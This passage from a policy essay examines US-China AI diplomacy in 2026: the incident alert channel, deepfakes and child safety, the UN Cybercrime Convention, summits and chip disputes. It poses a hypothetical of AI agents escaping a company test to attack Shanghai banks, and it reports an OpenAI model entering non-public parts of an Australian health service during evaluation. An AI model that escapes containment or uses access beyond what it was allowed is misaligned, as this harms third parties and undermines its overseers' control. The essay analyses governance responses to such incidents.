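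| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | Human involvement in military decisions, according to Bessent | Which decisions, and whether China describes it the same way |

### Deepfakes, fraud and children on the agenda

Bessent's speech of 10 November gives the fullest public list of what Washington wants. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted them to have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. China's public summary of the September agreement includes the incident channel but does not mention testing before release or human judgment.

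Xi's list is shorter and more general. According to Xinhua's report of the September talks, he proposed that the two countries discuss AI's risks and benefits, prevent its misuse, and keep it under human control. "Misuse" could cover a sexual deepfake or a biological weapon, so both governments can agree to prevent it without revealing which one they have in mind.

| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
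|---|---|---|
| Human control | Yes | Yes |
| Misuse, in general terms | Yes, in 2024 | Yes, in September 2026 |
| Alerts about serious incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Testing before release | Yes, in November 2026 | Not in the public summaries |
| US technology restrictions | Defended as necessary | Criticised |
| Online fraud | Not as an AI subject | Yes, as police cooperation |
| Deepfakes | No | No |
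| Child safety | No | No |

Deepfakes and child safety do not appear in the published accounts of the AI talks in Geneva, Washington or Shenzhen, although some Chinese experts have proposed discussing both. In Shenzhen, Xi praised joint work against telephone and online fraud, but he grouped it with work on drugs and the return of illegal immigrants and discussed AI separately.

Police are therefore already cooperating on a near-term harm. Detectives can pursue a gang that uses cloned voices as they would any other, without waiting for AI specialists to agree. This weakens the claim that different priorities prevent cooperation, though it also means that the AI dialogue adds little for fraud victims.

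The absence of child protection from the agenda is harder to interpret. Both governments regulate chatbots or sexual images at home, so neither is indifferent. They may think each can protect its own children through its own laws. That is mostly true for companion chatbots with a local provider, but much less true for websites run from abroad.

### An AI-run attack on banks

Suppose a swarm of AI agents escapes from a test at an American company and disrupts payment systems at several banks in Shanghai. The banks notice first. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report a significant cyber incident to the authorities within an hour. Beijing would therefore learn of the attack quickly, but it would not know who was behind it.

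The American company might know the cause but has weaker reporting duties. California gives a frontier developer up to 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and an attack that only disrupts payments might not meet the law's definition of one. No federal law requires frontier developers to report such incidents, because Congress has not passed the FRONTIER Act. A developer that wanted help would probably contact the federal government voluntarily.

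Washington would then have to decide whether to use the channel. Bessent's description suggests that it should, since the incident is serious and involves an American model. But the published agreement sets no deadline or penalty for silence, and it doesn't specify who in Beijing would answer. The Treasury seems a natural choice to run the American end, given Bessent's part in the talks and the department's interest in banks, but the government has not announced this.

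The message could still be very valuable. Chinese officials who see American software attacking their banks might assume that the US government ordered it, and a prompt explanation could stop them from retaliating. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, quoted in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), points out that a channel for such messages does not require the two countries to trust each other first, only to recognise that both are vulnerable. Sun would add named contacts, emergency procedures and a way of classifying incidents.

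Beijing might not believe the explanation, or might be unable to get one. A telephone line is useful only if someone with authority answers it. In 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts.

In the reverse case, criminals in a third country download a Chinese open model, adapt it and attack banks in New York. Bessent has said people are already using "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks. The developer cannot see what happens on the criminals' computers, so Beijing may have nothing to report. Washington could use the channel to ask for technical help, but the published agreement does not oblige China to give it. The alert system was designed for accidents at large companies, so it does not work well for models that anyone can copy.

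The two countries are most likely to disagree about smaller incidents. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients. If the service had been Chinese, Washington might have considered the incident too minor for an alert, while Beijing would probably have been alarmed to find an American model inside a government system. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other, so one could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

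This is a real problem, but it has little to do with how each government ranks catastrophe and everyday harm. Both want to protect their banks. When deciding whether to report an accident, a government weighs, among other things, the danger of being misunderstood against the embarrassment of admitting a weakness to a rival.

### A foreign service that makes sexual deepfakes of children

Suppose instead that boys at a school in Ohio use a website run from a Chinese city to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into sexual images. The website harms identifiable children in another country but doesn't threaten national security, so officials would almost certainly not use the incident channel.

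The girls' families would have to start with American law. The Take It Down Act lets them ask a social network to remove the pictures within 48 hours. Online companies that learn of child sexual abuse material on their services must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which can pass reports to police abroad. These duties deal with the images, but closing the website requires help from China.

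Beijing has its own reasons to help, since Chinese law bans producing pornography for profit. But its measures on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China, so a website that accepts only foreign customers might avoid the filing system. American investigators could ask for evidence under a legal assistance agreement the two countries signed in 2000, but a formal request can take months. The AI agreement does not require either government to tell the other when it finds such a site.

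If the website were in the United States and the children in China, the CAC could block the site and order Chinese platforms to delete the images. It would still depend on American police to catch the operator.

| Question | Attack on banks | Deepfake service |
|---|---|---|
| Who notices first? | The banks or the developer | A victim, a school or a platform |
| Would officials use the incident channel? | Probably | Almost certainly not |
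| Does the published agreement require an alert? | No clear duty | No |
| What other route exists? | Cybersecurity and diplomatic contacts | Police and legal assistance |
| What is the main weakness? | No agreed threshold | Slow help from the other country |

Adding deepfakes to the incident channel would be a poor solution because officials would receive far more reports than they could handle, and might miss a report of an incident affecting a whole country's banks. A police contact with a deadline for preserving evidence would help the girls in Ohio more.

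### The UN Cybercrime Convention

The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, could provide such contacts. Countries that join must name a contact point available at all hours and help each other preserve and collect electronic evidence.

Article 14 requires members to criminalise producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material. The definition includes material that "represents" a child in real or simulated sexual activity. Members may limit the offence to material that shows an existing person or that visually depicts abuse, so the treaty should cover a realistic deepfake of a real schoolgirl even in a country that uses those limits.

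Article 16, on sharing intimate images without consent, is weaker on deepfakes. It protects adults, and it defines an intimate image as a visual recording that was private when someone made it. A deepfake doesn't record a private moment, so a prosecutor who relied only on the treaty's wording would have trouble applying it to one. A country could go further in its own law.

China signed the convention when it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. The United States did not sign there, although it had joined the consensus in the General Assembly. A country that signs is not bound until it ratifies the treaty and the treaty takes effect, which requires 40 ratifications.

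Technology companies and human rights groups fear that governments will use the convention's evidence-sharing powers against journalists and dissidents. The convention lets a country refuse some requests, but critics consider the safeguards too weak. American hesitation therefore doesn't mean that Washington cares less about abused children. Even on a crime that both governments condemn, the difference between their political systems hinders cooperation.

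### AI summits and the United Nations

In larger forums, the two countries agree most easily on texts that require little of them. Both endorsed the Bletchley declaration on the risks of frontier AI in 2023. In 2024, China cosponsored an American resolution on safe AI in the UN General Assembly, and the United States cosponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI skills. Both resolutions are nonbinding and passed without a vote.

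The US and Chinese positions have since moved apart. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and the United States refused. Both endorsed a declaration at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, but that declaration was voluntary.

The UN General Assembly created two bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts that assesses evidence about AI but does not prescribe policy. The other is a global dialogue in which governments discuss rules, with its first two meetings scheduled for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. China supports both. The United States, joined by only one other country, voted against appointing the panel's members in February 2026. The panel's work excludes military AI, so it will not help clarify what Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen.

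The Security Council also took up AI in September 2025 and September 2026. At the 2025 session, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can impose binding duties on every country, but the United States and China can each veto any action on AI that they strongly oppose.

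Trump repeated the American position in Shenzhen, opposing global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The next day, Trump claimed that he and Xi had agreed on joint safety rules. This does not necessarily contradict his opposition to global rules, since he seems willing to make arrangements with one powerful leader that he would not accept from an international body.

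Military AI follows a similar pattern. At a summit in Spain in February 2026, both countries declined to join dozens of others in signing a declaration on its responsible use. If Bessent is right about Shenzhen, nine months later they privately accepted a principle close to what they had declined to sign.

### China's proposed organisation

China has been building its own forum. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presents it as a way to share AI's benefits with poorer countries and to coordinate rules. Asia Times reported that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the global South, at the 2026 conference in Shanghai.

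An organisation of this kind could help countries that have no frontier developer and few testers. Many of them have more immediate worries than a runaway American model, such as fraud and the cost of computing power, so the organisation's agenda may be broader than that of the bilateral talks. But the US administration rejects global governance of AI and is unlikely to join a body that China proposed and would host. Without the United States, the organisation could set standards for its members' use of AI, but it would have no power over most of the companies that create frontier risk.

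Washington has rejected the Paris statement and the UN panel, both of which many of its allies support. Chip controls and fear of Chinese spying cannot fully explain these refusals, which are good evidence that priorities matter. The administration ranks growth and freedom of action above international rules on either catastrophic risk or everyday harm, so the usual contrast between the two does not explain the refusals either. It would probably object to a binding global treaty on deepfakes as well as to one on frontier models.

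### Chips, copying and mistrust

The public disputes in the bilateral talks are mostly about power. In Geneva in 2024, China complained about American technology restrictions. It was still complaining in November 2026, when a China Daily editorial accused Washington of contradicting itself by urging cooperation while limiting exports.

The restrictions are substantial. Bessent says the most advanced chip China can buy is Nvidia's H200, a second-tier chip, and only with a licence. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the Commerce Department also moved to limit Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad. Washington has security reasons for this, since the same chips can train a model that finds flaws in American networks. But the restrictions strengthen suspicion in Beijing that American safety proposals are a form of containment.

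Accusations of copying also make coordination harder. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to extract abilities from American models. The technique, called distillation, trains one model on another's answers. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the charge "groundless".

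A country that believes its rival is stealing from its laboratories will be reluctant to show that rival how it tests models. Some testing methods can be shared safely. Explaining how to look for deceptive behaviour reveals less than sharing the results for a particular model, which might show a rival exactly where to attack. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but warns that distrust could hinder even those.

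These disputes have not prevented talks. Bessent announced the dialogue 12 days after the accusations of copying, and the leaders met three days after the new chip restrictions. But the disputes may have limited what the talks achieved. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) quotes George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group, who thinks both sides may prefer easier subjects such as farm trade while they build trust.

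How much trust an agreement requires depends on how easily each country can check the other's claims. China can check a warning about an attack on its banks by inspecting the banks, but it cannot easily check whether an American officer approved a military operation planned by software, because both the software and the chain of command are secret. A limit on AI training would also be hard to verify. Large data centres are visible from space, but inspectors would also need to know what the computers inside were doing, and companies would fear exposing their trade secrets.

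The arrangement also leaves out companies. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore quoted by Lim and Kok, thinks the alert system is achievable but notes this gap. The firms that train the models would usually learn of an accident before their governments did. Harjani expects them to keep seeking an advantage whatever diplomats agree.

The best evidence that different priorities block coordination is the timing of the new talks. Official AI talks lapsed for two years after Geneva and resumed in May 2026, weeks after Anthropic's Mythos led Washington to rank frontier risk higher. Washington may have had nothing to discuss until it took the danger more seriously. But Trump and Xi were also repairing trade relations that spring, which made every kind of dialogue easier, so the timing doesn't prove that the change in priorities restarted the talks.

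The United States and China rank frontier risk and near-term harm differently, but so far this seems to be only a minor obstacle to narrow agreements between them. Rivalry and mistrust better explain the lack of such agreements, and American opposition to global rules explains most of the difficulty in reaching agreement in wider international forums.

### Evidence that priorities are the real barrier

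Several developments would count against that judgement:

- Negotiators may fail to define an incident because they fear different things. If Beijing insisted on including AI-made political rumours and Washington would accept only cyberattacks and weapons, priorities would be the obstacle. A quarrel over how much technical detail to reveal would point to mistrust.
- The two governments may settle their dispute over chips. If the AI talks then stayed as thin as they are now, chips were not what held them back.
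- China may reach detailed agreements on content or child safety with countries that share its concerns, while its talks with Washington on the same subjects fail for lack of American interest.
- A future administration may accept international AI rules and still be unable to agree with Beijing on which harms they should cover.

Joint work against sexual deepfakes of children would be a particularly useful test, because it needs no advanced chips and reveals nothing about frontier models. If the two governments managed it while their talks on frontier models remained stalled, rivalry over the technology would be the more likely barrier. If they failed at both, a refusal to share evidence with the other country's police would suggest mistrust, while a failure to assign anyone to the work would suggest that at least one government did not consider it important enough.
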